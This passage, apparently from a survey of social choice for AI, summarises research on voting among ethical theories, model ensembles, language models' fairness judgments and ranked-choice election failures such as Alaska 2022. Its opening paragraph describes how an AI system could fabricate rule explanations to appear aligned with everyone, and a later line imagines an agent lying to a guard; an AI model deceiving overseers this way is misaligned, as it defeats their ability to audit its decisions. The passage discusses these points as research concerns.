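Each claimed rule has the properties the critic wants and gives the published result. Abramowitz and Mattei point out that such an explanation can be found for every set of ballots, and that only later decisions may expose the deception. They worry that AI systems could generate such explanations to appear aligned with everyone. Their proof and constructed examples show that the deception is possible, but not that any system practises it. The argument still gives auditors a reason to ask what a system would have decided on different inputs.

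### Votes among ethical theories

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes an early experiment in which ethical theories vote on what a single agent does. The agent's designers are unsure which theory is right, so they give each one a credence, the probability that it is correct. Ecoffet and Lehman trained such agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one.

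Ecoffet and Lehman wanted a theory's influence to depend on its credence, a principle they call proportional say. Adding up the theories' raw scores, weighted by credence, would violate this principle because theories with larger scores would have more influence.

Nash voting, one of their schemes, gives each theory a budget of votes in proportion to its credence. A learning algorithm casts these votes to promote the outcomes that rank highly under the theory. This keeps influence proportional but is bad at finding compromises. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and three actions score 1, 0 and 0.9 under the first theory and 0, 1 and 0.9 under the second. The third action is nearly ideal under both, but it can lose because each theory's votes go to its own top-scoring action.

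Variance voting handles this case better by choosing the compromise. It rescales each theory's scores to have the same average and spread, then adds them up weighted by credence. In a single decision, it also meets the Pareto condition, because rescaling never changes how a theory ranks the actions.

Variance voting violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose an agent has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which scores diverting the trolley at −1 and doing nothing at −5. It has 40 per cent credence in a theory that forbids causing harm, which scores them at −1 and 0. With only these two options, rescaling turns each theory's scores into +1 and −1, so the agent follows the theory with more credence and diverts the trolley. Suppose the agent can also press a button that destroys the world, which utilitarianism scores at −1,000 and the other theory at −10. The −1,000 makes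 the difference between one death and five almost disappear from utilitarianism's rescaled scores. Doing nothing now wins by 0.75 to 0.66, although both theories rank the button last. Ecoffet and Lehman used a doomsday option of this kind to demonstrate the problem.

Voting at every step has the same problem as making group decisions one at a time. The agent might lie to a guard because, under utilitarianism, the lie is a step towards saving more people. If the other theory then wins the next vote, the agent may have lied for nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman reduce this risk by estimating each action's value from what the agent will actually do next, rather than from what the theory would recommend.

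The experimenters wrote the theories' scores by hand, so the results show what each voting scheme does with given scores, but not how a deployed system could work out what an ethical theory implies about a real situation.

### Agreement as a proxy for truth

A vote among ethical theories has no answer key, but an exam question does, and when several language models answer one, developers often use their agreement as a proxy for the right answer. The usual justification is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two answers, that each voter is right with the same probability, and that their errors are independent. If that probability is above one half, the majority in an odd-sized group of three or more is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

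For example, suppose five voters are each right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

| Number of voters who are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309 |
| 4 | 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360 |
| 5 | 0.7⁵ = 0.168 |

If five voters are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 25 such voters, the figure is about 98 per cent. If all the voters make the same errors, however, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, however many voters there are. If the five vote identically on half of the questions and independently on the rest, the majority is right about 77 per cent of the time.

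Under the theorem, voting also lowers accuracy when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each of the five voters is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 32 per cent of the time. On questions that mislead most models, adding voters makes the result worse.

Majority voting treats all voters equally and never overrules a unanimous group. Equal treatment is part of what makes a vote fair when the voters are people with a stake in the outcome. Language models answering a factual question have no claim to equal treatment, so the only reason to count them equally would be that they are equally reliable. Their unanimity is likewise worth trusting only if they are unlikely to share a mistake.

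### Giving better models more votes

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) work out how much weight each model should have. If errors are independent and wrong answers are equally likely, the best weight for a model with accuracy x on questions with K options is

log((K − 1) × x / (1 − x))

On questions with two options, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. The better model therefore outvotes five of the weaker ones. If all models are equally accurate, the weights are equal and majority voting is the best method.

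Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, which developers often don't have. Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy from how often the models agree, since accurate models tend to agree with one another. Their tests used real models, which matters because models that share errors also agree, and the method can then overestimate their accuracy.

The experiments combined GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The tasks were choosing which of two AI answers people would prefer (UltraFeedback), answering four-option exam questions (MMLU), and predicting which women would drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers run by the Indian charity ARMMAN.

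| Accuracy (%) | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, four models | 72.21 | 89.32 | 85.24 |
| Weighted vote, four models | 73.66 | 90.37 | 85.78 |
| Best single model | 73.14 | 91.02 | 85.32 |
| Majority vote, eight models | 70.23 | 87.19 | 84.40 |

The weighted vote beat majority voting on every task, but by less than 1.5 percentage points. On the exam questions, the best single model beat both, although nobody could have identified it without an answer key. Adding four weaker models from the same families made majority voting worse on every task. Condorcet's theorem guarantees gains from a larger group only if the new members are as good as the old ones and make independent mistakes.

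Ai and colleagues also picked out 13,886 exam questions on which at least two of the four models gave the same wrong answer. Majority voting was right on 17.23 per cent of these and the weighted vote on 24.79 per cent. Majority voting scored low largely because of how they chose the questions, since the right answer can at best tie when two of the four models agree on a wrong one. The weighted vote can break ties in favour of the better models, but it still got about three-quarters of the questions wrong.

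A popular remedy for mistaken human crowds is to ask people to predict how others will answer, then pick the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than predicted. Ai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a version of this method gives the right answer a smaller expected lead than majority voting does when language models vote. In their example, two models are always right and two guess between two options. Majority voting is right seven times out of eight, but the surprisingly popular answer is right only three times out of four.

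Some of the models also broke neutrality as voters. On the ARMMAN questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the first option 76 per cent of the time, while Qwen2.5-3B chose it only 21 per cent. The stronger models chose it about half the time. Shuffling the options stops this bias from favouring any particular answer, but it does not make the biased model's vote informative.

### When the minority is right

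In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. Each model answered alone, read the others' answers over two rounds, and then voted. The majority was right 74.3 per cent of the time. The models split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of those (25.5 per cent).

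He and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors, but the figure does not show that by itself. If three models answered two-option questions independently, each with an accuracy of 74.5 per cent, the dissenter would also be right in 25.5 per cent of splits. Better evidence is that neither the majority nor the minority had the right answer on 15.7 per cent of all questions. Three independent models that were each right 70 per cent of the time would all be wrong on less than 3 per cent. The experiment cannot separate the possible causes, which include similar training data, unusually hard questions and the debate itself. Models that have read one another's answers are no longer independent.

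Only 25.5 per cent of dissenters were right, so always siding with them would greatly reduce accuracy. The practical question is when to overrule the majority. He and colleagues first let GPT-4o read the debates and decide. It overruled the majority 164 times, rightly in 70 cases and wrongly in 94, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Its choices were better than chance, since 43 per cent of the dissenters it backed were right. But overruling the majority raises accuracy only if the dissenter is right more than half the time, so GPT-4o did harm by intervening too readily. He and colleagues conclude that it shares the debaters' blind spots, which may also be true.

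In their own method, He and colleagues use a small statistical classifier trained on features of the debate, such as how much support each side's reasoning received and who changed their mind. It overruled the majority 48 times, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. That gain is probably somewhat optimistic, because they chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they report results on, and one benchmark had only 33 splits. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the best gain was 1.1 points. The classifier also relied on GPT-4o for eight of its 22 features.

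In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) look at the models' reasoning instead of their behaviour. Their method merges the models' chains of reasoning into a tree, where shared steps form the trunk and disagreements form branches. At each fork, another language model compares the next few steps on each branch and picks the better-supported branch. In one example, this exposed a mix-up between quantities for pizzas of different sizes on one branch and an extra person added to the party on another.

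Yang and colleagues tested the method with small Llama and Qwen models in four existing systems for combining agents. Averaged over four benchmarks, the method was about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting. The gain depended on how good the models already were. On school mathematics problems, the gain was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

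When the majority was wrong on these problems but some model had the right answer, the method found that answer 65 per cent of the time. Majority voting, by definition, never finds it in such cases. But the method also overturned about 3 per cent of correct majorities. Because correct majorities are usually much more common than correct minorities, even a small error rate can cancel much of the gain.

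The method cannot help when every model makes the same mistake, because it needs at least one correct dissenting answer. Much of its success also depends on training the auditing model with known answers, in cases chosen so that the number of supporters did not indicate which branch was correct. He and colleagues likewise needed known answers to train their classifier and set its thresholds. Developers who rely on votes because they lack known answers would have to train on other questions that have them, and hope that the models go wrong in similar ways on both. All three studies also used models well behind the best of late 2026, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence about current systems, and researchers would need to measure again whether newer models share fewer errors.

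## Experiments on what people and language models judge to be fair

A division of goods has no answer key, so researchers who study how language models divide things have assessed the models' choices against formal fairness conditions and people's judgments, two standards that often conflict.

### Five conditions for dividing goods

Suppose three heirs are dividing six objects that they cannot cut up or share. One of them, Dora, values the objects at 9, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2, a total of 30, and values any bundle at the sum of its objects. Theorists mainly use five conditions for such cases:

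- Envy-freeness: nobody values another person's bundle more than their own.
- Proportionality: everyone gets at least an equal fraction of the total, as they value it. For Dora this is a third of 30, or 10.
- Maximin share: everyone gets at least what they could guarantee themselves by dividing the objects into bundles and taking the worst one.
- Envy-freeness up to one good: if someone envies another person, removing a single object from that person's bundle would end the envy.
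- Proportionality up to one good: anyone who has less than an equal fraction would reach it with one more object.

Dora's maximin share is 9, because she can make bundles worth 11, 10 and 9. To do better she would need three bundles worth exactly 10, and no combination that includes the object worth 9 adds up to 10. The table applies the conditions from her point of view, but a division has to meet them from every heir's.

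| Dora's bundle | Other bundles, as Dora values them | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| 9 + 2 = 11 | 7 + 3 = 10 and 5 + 4 = 9 | All five |
| 7 + 3 = 10 | 9 + 4 = 13 and 5 + 2 = 7 | All except envy-freeness |
| 9 | 7 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 19 and 2 | Maximin share, proportionality up to one good |
| 5 + 3 = 8 | 9 + 2 = 11 and 7 + 4 = 11 | Envy-freeness and proportionality, each up to one good |
| 2 | 7 + 5 + 3 = 15 and 9 + 4 = 13 | Proportionality up to one good |

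Theorists introduced the weaker conditions because the stronger ones are sometimes impossible to meet. If two people both want a diamond and there is nothing else to divide, giving it to either one is neither envy-free nor proportional. Envy-freeness up to one good is always possible if each person values a set of objects at the sum of their separate values. One way to achieve it is for people to take turns picking their favourite remaining object. Each person likes each of their own picks at least as much as anyone else's next pick, so removing another person's first pick would remove any envy of that person.

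The weaker conditions can permit very unequal results. When two people divide a single diamond, one of them gets nothing, yet the division meets all three conditions. Removing the diamond would end the loser's envy, and adding it to the loser's bundle would give the loser more than half of the total value. The loser's maximin share is zero, because any division of one diamond into two bundles leaves one bundle empty.

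### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares the judgments of language models with answers that an earlier study collected from 150 people in 2024, mostly in the United States and Canada. In each question, the participant is one of four pirates who share ten items. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the participant, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73.

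Each person answered ten questions under one of five treatments, with 30 people in each:

| Treatment | Bundles shown | Values shown | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Own | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
| T2 | Everyone's | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
| T3 | Everyone's | Own | Keep your share or swap? |
| T4 | Everyone's | Own, and others' for their own and the participant's bundle | Is your share acceptable? |
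| T5 | Everyone's | As in T4 | Keep your share or swap? |

Han and colleagues counted "yes" or a refusal to swap as a judgment that the share was fair. They gave each model the same questions as each of the 150 people, in the same order, along with the model's own earlier answers, which produced about 1,500 answers per model. The table gives the percentage of shares judged fair, by the condition that the division met. For the three columns on weaker conditions, the researchers chose divisions in which the participant either had less than a quarter of the total or envied someone.

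| | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Proportional up to one good | Envy-free up to one good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 66.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Phi-4 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 19.3 | 21.3 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.2 | 40.7 | 12.3 | 15.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2 | 55.3 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 81.7 | 58.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.8 | 52.7 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 12.1 |
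| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.3 | 48.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0 | 47.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4.2 |

People and all seven models accepted envy-free divisions most often, then proportional ones, then those that met only a weaker condition, but the gaps between these rates differed greatly. People accepted divisions of the last kind nearly half the time, while GPT-5.6 Terra almost never did. Only DeepSeek-70B came close to the human pattern throughout.

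Small differences between the last three columns mean little. The figures for the two envy conditions leave out T1, in which people could not see what others had and accepted most shares. People's judgments of the three weaker conditions did not differ significantly in an analysis that accounted for repeated answers from the same person.

The models' individual answers matched those of the paired person between 55 and 67 per cent of the time. Agreement was highest when the bundle was very small or worth at least half the treasure, and people also agreed most with one another in those cases. Larger models and models built for extended reasoning were not reliably closer to people. Phi-4, one of the smallest models, matched people best.

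In T5, where participants knew what a swap would do for the other pirate, people took a swap that benefited both sides in 47.5 per cent of the cases where one was available. The models did so in 80 to 85 per cent. Some of the remaining answers may have been different swaps that the participant liked better. People also gave up value to help another pirate in 17 per cent of the cases where they could, whereas six of the seven models never did.

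Han and colleagues had another language model classify three models' written reasoning to learn which standard they applied. When the models saw only their own bundle, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When offered a swap, they usually compared their own payoffs, unless the division was envy-free. Replacing the pirates with siblings or refugees made little difference, and telling a model that it was generous or selfish had no consistent effect on its acceptance rate.

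A model with a high standard of fairness may be a riskier negotiator than it looks. When no envy-free division exists, it may turn down a deal that the person it represents would have accepted, and leave everyone worse off.

### Dividing goods among others

A model that divides goods among people has to find a fair division as well as recognise one. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested this on four models from 2024. They asked each model 100 times for the fairest division in each of ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in a 2007 study.

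In one problem, three people divide three objects and 5 units of money:

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the object with their own number, their objects are worth 45, 40 and 45 to them. Giving the money to Person 2 gives everyone 45, but Person 3 then envies Person 1, whose object is worth 50 to Person 3. Giving the money to Person 3 instead ends the envy and leaves the three with 45, 40 and 50. The largest possible sum is 140, which requires giving Person 3 two objects and Person 1 none.

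People proposed the equal division 55 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 8 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2 per cent. The other two models never proposed it. The next table gives the percentage of answers with each property over all ten problems. An answer can have several properties.

| | Largest sum | Pareto efficient | Envy-free | Best for the worst-off | Smallest gap between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
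| People | 12.4 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 68.7 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2 | 71.0 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 39.7 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 7.9 |

No single welfare function fits these answers. Llama 3 came closest to maximising the sum, but maximised it in little more than a third of its answers. The models differed most clearly from people in seldom minimising inequality.

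This may reflect the models' methods more than their values. Hosseini and Khanna found that the models often handed out objects one at a time to people who valued them highly, and made mistakes when comparing numbers. When the models could pick from a short list of divisions instead of working one out, GPT-4o chose the equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70 per cent of the time in four of the five, while the other two models still almost never chose it.

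In one of these problems, one person values three objects at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. One option gives each person a value of 35 and throws one object away. Another gives them 45 and 40. GPT-4o and Claude's preference for equality usually led them to pick the first option, which violates the Pareto condition because both people would have preferred the second.

Telling the models what to care about had limited effect. When the prompt described them as caring about inequality, GPT-4o found a division with the smallest possible gap about 17 per cent of the time, and the other models hardly ever did. Descriptions that stressed envy or the worst-off person worked better for GPT-4o and Claude, but fewer than half of their answers gave the intended kind of division.

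### Handing out work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models each assign mathematics and general knowledge questions to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability, in 63 sequences of 50 questions. If a recipient failed a question, the allocating model could give it to another recipient.

Shi and colleagues treated each assignment as a job opportunity and the number of assignments as the recipient's welfare. They measured efficiency as correct answers per unit of cost, and fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, so that 1 means equal shares. The overall score is fairness multiplied by efficiency, averaged over the sequences. They multiplied the two so that an allocator could not score well by sacrificing one for the other.

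| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5 High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

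The product does not do what they wanted, because the rule that favours the most efficient recipients outscores all 20 models despite being far more unequal than any of them. Its efficiency is high enough to make up for its inequality, just as the product of two people's welfare is higher for (20,1) than for (4,4). Random choice also outscores 15 of the models.

Shi and colleagues describe most of the models as utilitarian, but their experiment does not support this label. Total welfare in this benchmark is the total number of assignments, which grows only when recipients fail and the model has to reassign a question. The efficiency measure reflects the interests of whoever wants the answers, and the models did poorly on it too, scoring between 35 and 69, compared with 122 for the simple rule. This was partly because some of them relied more on the recipients' initial ratings than on their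 results. The models spread the work unequally without gaining much efficiency.

Prompts did shift the balance between fairness and efficiency. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each choice in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. In ten of the models, threatening penalties for inequality or promising rewards for equality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to fairness as a norm or a value raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03.

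### Choosing for people who differ in patience

Jackson and Yariv studied how people choose on behalf of others who discount the future at different rates. Sixty people took part in six sessions at a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. After every round, a computer paired participants at random and paid each one as a member of the group their partner had chosen for. They earned $39 on average, plus $5 for showing up.

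To control each group member's patience, Jackson and Yariv used blue, red and grey tokens to represent three periods instead of imposing real delays. A blue token was worth 1 cent to everyone, a red one was worth the member's discount factor in cents, and a grey one was worth the square of that factor. Participants in the main sessions saw only the resulting payoffs, but their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in additional sessions that displayed the tokens and discount factors.

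In the first pair of choices, one member has a discount factor of 0.2 and another has 0.9. The third member gets 80 whatever happens.

| Option | Impatient member | Patient member | Third member | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 next period | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 next period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 in two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

Someone who adds up payoffs takes the 105 when it is available now but prefers the 160 when both payments are delayed by one more period. More than a third of the participants reversed their preference in this way.

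Across three pairs of this kind, Jackson and Yariv classified three-quarters of the 60 participants as present-biased, meaning their reversals favoured the earlier payment when it was immediate. Only one participant was time consistent. The rest reversed in the opposite direction or in no clear pattern.

Jackson and Yariv also estimated how each person weighed the sum of the payoffs against their spread, measured by the standard deviation. Just under a third acted as pure utilitarians, and the others gave some weight to equality, though usually not much. The payoff of the worst-off member had little separate influence. A formula with the same weights for everyone matched about 72 per cent of choices, and using separate weights for each person raised this to 82 per cent.

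People who saw only payoffs could not know that two of their choices were the same decision at different dates. A participant who added up every payoff correctly would count as present-biased despite using a single principle throughout. The experiment therefore shows that common ways of weighing other people's interests produce reversals, not that people make a plan and abandon it. Jackson and Yariv's theorem about groups with different discount factors would lead one to expect such reversals.

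Other principles do not reverse in this example. The product of the payoffs is higher for the 105 in both choices, because a delay multiplies each member's payoff by the same factor in both options. This holds for single payments, but the theorem still applies to longer streams.

### Human judgment as the standard

Yaari and Bar-Hillel argued in 1984 that theories of distributive justice must fit people's moral intuitions. The pirate study gives some support for testing theories against people's judgments. People accepted shares more often when the division met a stronger condition, although nobody had told them the conditions. Their judgments can also show that a test is too weak. Proportionality up to one good allows Dora to receive 2 out of 30, and people rejected more than half of the shares in that category.

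But people's answers depended heavily on which question they were asked. When they could see the whole division, they judged 73 per cent of shares fair if asked whether the share was acceptable, and 31 per cent if asked whether they wanted to swap. That 42-point gap is as large as the gap between envy-free divisions and divisions that are envy-free only up to one good. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers varied much less, at 30 and 26 per cent for the same two questions.

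Some of this instability comes from how the researchers counted answers. They counted a swap as a judgment that the share was unfair, but a person can think their share fair and still swap it to get a better one or to help another pirate. Han and colleagues point out that the two questions involve different decisions. "Acceptable" also differs slightly in meaning from "fair", and the models accepted fewer shares when the question used "fair" instead of "acceptable".

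What people seem to value also depends on what a study lets them express. Envy-freeness mattered most in the pirate study, while equal payoffs mattered a great deal in Herreiner and Puppe's problems. But the pirate study did not include equal payoffs as a condition, and in three of its five treatments participants could not have judged whether payoffs were equal, because they did not know how much the others valued their bundles. Neither study gave people information about need or merit, which would matter to anyone dividing disaster supplies or an inheritance.

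Cases where people's considered answers conflict with a formal condition are harder. In nine of Herreiner and Puppe's ten problems, every division with the smallest gap was Pareto inefficient, yet many people proposed such divisions. Someone could defend their judgment by saying that equality is worth some waste. Their answers also hardly changed when they were themselves among the recipients, which is some evidence of impartiality. But a defender of the Pareto condition can object that the waste helps no one. Counting answers cannot settle this dispute, because it is about whether the majority has a good reason.

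People also disagree with one another. If 46 per cent accept a share and 54 per cent reject it, a researcher who takes the majority view as the human standard has applied a choice rule to their judgments and needs to justify that rule.

Agreement with people can become another proxy. Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 and Gemma 3 on the human answers. After training, Phi-4 agreed with people more often on questions about acceptability, but it did so by giving the most common answer instead of separating fair shares from unfair ones. A model that always answered "yes" to those questions would match people 73 per cent of the time when the whole division was visible.

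Human judgments are most useful where they are consistent across people and questions. People largely agreed about very small and very large shares. Acceptance generally fell when the question changed to swapping, with envy-free divisions the main exception. A condition that conflicts with these judgments probably needs to be revised. Human judgments help much less in choosing among the three weaker conditions, which matter most when no envy-free division exists.

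## Records from elections and AI systems in use

Researchers have collected the complete ranked ballots from hundreds of American elections held since 2004. Anyone can recount them under another rule or check whether a result violated an axiom. Most of these elections used instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting. If no candidate has a majority of first-choice votes, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest and transfer those ballots to each voter's next remaining choice. They repeat this until one candidate has a majority of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate.

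*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) gives an example with 19 voters. Six rank the candidates A, B, C; eight rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and one ranks them C, B, A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, who has the fewest first places. Four of C's five ballots then go to A, who beats B by 10 to 9. But A has the most last places and the lowest Borda score, 16 against 23 for B and 18 for C. Instant-runoff voting can therefore elect the weakest candidate by these two measures, though it never elects the candidate with the fewest first places or one who loses to every rival head to head.

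### How often the axioms fail

How often such results occur depends on what one assumes about voters. Under impartial culture, where each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, McCune and Wilson calculate that the winner of a large three-candidate election has the lowest Borda score 2.8 per cent of the time and the most last-place rankings 7.2 per cent of the time. If every possible tally of ballots is equally likely instead, the figures are 1.8 and 6.4 per cent. In some simulations of very polarised electorates, the candidate furthest from the voters on average won more than 20 per cent of elections. McCune and Wilson found that weak winners were uncommon in real elections from Australia, Scotland and the United States.

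Impartial culture exaggerates because it makes almost every contest close. Each ranking gets nearly the same number of ballots, so small accidents decide who wins. The exaggeration is easy to see with majority cycles. With very many such voters, the chance that no candidate beats every other is about 9 per cent for three candidates and about 37 per cent for seven. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted how often real ballots contained a majority favourite:

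| Ballots | Number of elections | Share with a majority favourite |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australia | 328 | 100% |
| Polls on a free internet service | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The Scottish elections had seven candidates on average, yet only 1.3 per cent lacked a majority favourite. A quarter of the internet polls lacked one, but not necessarily because opinions cycled. The polls with a majority favourite had only 33 ballots on average, and in polls that small a tie between two options can also leave no favourite.

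Cycles occur in real elections. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, head-to-head comparisons showed Mike Hutchinson beating Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beating Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beating Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won, though a mistake in the counting procedure had first given the seat to Resnick. Testing the rule against axioms would not have revealed that mistake, because the axioms describe the rule and not the software.

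Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms*, proposes a standard between the worst case and the random electorate. An imaginary adversary picks each voter's underlying tendencies, which may be correlated in any way, and then independent random noise disturbs every ballot. A rule's score is the probability that it meets the axiom under the adversary's most damaging choice:

score(rule, n) = lowest value, over the adversary's choices for n voters, of Pr(the axiom holds)

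For the Condorcet condition, that any majority favourite must win, this score can approach zero under rules such as plurality. If a population has preferences like those of the 21 voters in the earlier example, with A first on the most ballots but C the majority favourite, adding voters makes the failure more certain. Participation, the requirement that nobody gains by staying at home, scores much higher. One ballot matters only when the count is nearly tied, and with n voters the chance of a near tie shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so an electorate four times as large has about half the risk.

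Xia checked 315 sets of real election ballots. Instant-runoff voting met the Condorcet condition in 99.7 per cent of them, plurality in 96.8 per cent and the Borda count in 92.4 per cent. A rule meets the condition automatically when no candidate would beat each of the others head to head. Xia's participation axiom concerns a single voter abstaining, but in Alaska thousands would have had to abstain to change the result.

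*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) is the fullest count of failures in American elections. It covers 182 elections in which no candidate won a majority of first-place votes, because most failures can occur only in these.

| Failure | Share of elections |
|---|---|
| The majority favourite loses | 1.1% |
| Removing losing candidates would change the winner | 1.6% |
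| More support would make the winner lose | 1.6% |
| Less support would make a loser win | 1.1% |
| Some voters would do better by ranking fewer candidates or staying at home | 0.5% |
| Some voters would do better by moving a compromise candidate to first place | 3.8% |
| The winner ends with less than half of all ballots cast | about 52% |

The rates would be even lower if the table included the hundred or more elections that someone won outright. But some rates could be slightly too low, because the researchers' program searches for harmful changes to the ballots and may miss some of those changes. Rates may also differ in other countries and under other rules. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) cites an estimate that more support for the winner could probably have reversed the result in a fifth of past French presidential elections, which use a related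 two-round system. That estimate did not come from complete ballots.

The last row is the exception to the good record. In 95 of the 182 elections, the instant-runoff winner had a majority only of the ballots still counted in the final round, although advocates often promise that the method guarantees majority winners. In a 2010 race in San Francisco, the winner finished with 24.3 per cent of all ballots cast. Some voters choose not to rank every candidate, and no rule can produce a majority when none exists. In other cases, the ballot limits how many candidates voters can rank. Minneapolis, for example, allows only three. The winner fell short of half of all ballots cast in 57 of the 72 elections where such limits prevented a full ranking, and in 38 of the other 110.

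Switching voting rules replaces some failures with others. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, recounted ballots from 421 American instant-runoff elections using five versions of the Borda count. Under all five, gaining support can never hurt a candidate, but voters would more often have benefited from leaving candidates off their ballots or ranking a compromise candidate higher. Voters and candidates might have behaved differently under a Borda count, though, and a recount cannot show how.

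### Alaska's special election of August 2022

Alaska first used instant-runoff voting to fill the seat of Don Young, a congressman who had died in office. The three candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, both Republicans. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) reconstructed the ballots, leaving out write-in candidates, in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*.

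| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

In Alaska's 2022 special election for the U.S. House, Begich had the fewest first-choice votes and was eliminated. His ballots gave Palin 27,053 more votes and Peltola 15,467, so Peltola won by 91,266 to 86,026. But Begich would have beaten either rival head to head. He would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451, counting his own 53,810 first-choice votes and the 34,049 Palin voters who ranked him second. He would have beaten Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) confirms from the state's vote records that a majority preferred him to each rival.

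The result broke several other axioms too. Palin lost to both rivals head to head, yet Begich would have won if she had not run. If 6,000 of the people who voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated before Begich, and Peltola's added support would have made her lose to him by 85,451 to 87,859. If instead 6,000 of those who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed at home, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451, and the absent voters would have got their second choice rather than their last. Any number of such absences from 5,164 to 8,407 would have made Begich the winner. With fewer, Palin would still have stayed ahead of him, and with more, he would not have beaten Peltola.

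All this happened because the count ignored most second choices. As *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) points out, it used only those on Begich's ballots. The second choices of the 47,407 Peltola voters who ranked Begich second did not affect the result. A Borda count that splits a point equally between unranked candidates would have elected Begich with about 212,000 points, ahead of Peltola with 187,000 and Palin with 167,000.

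Begich's head-to-head lead over Peltola is probably real, even though 21,272 people ranked only Palin and so expressed no preference between the two. Peltola would have needed about 70 per cent of those voters to overtake him, but among Palin voters who named a second choice, 90 per cent named Begich.

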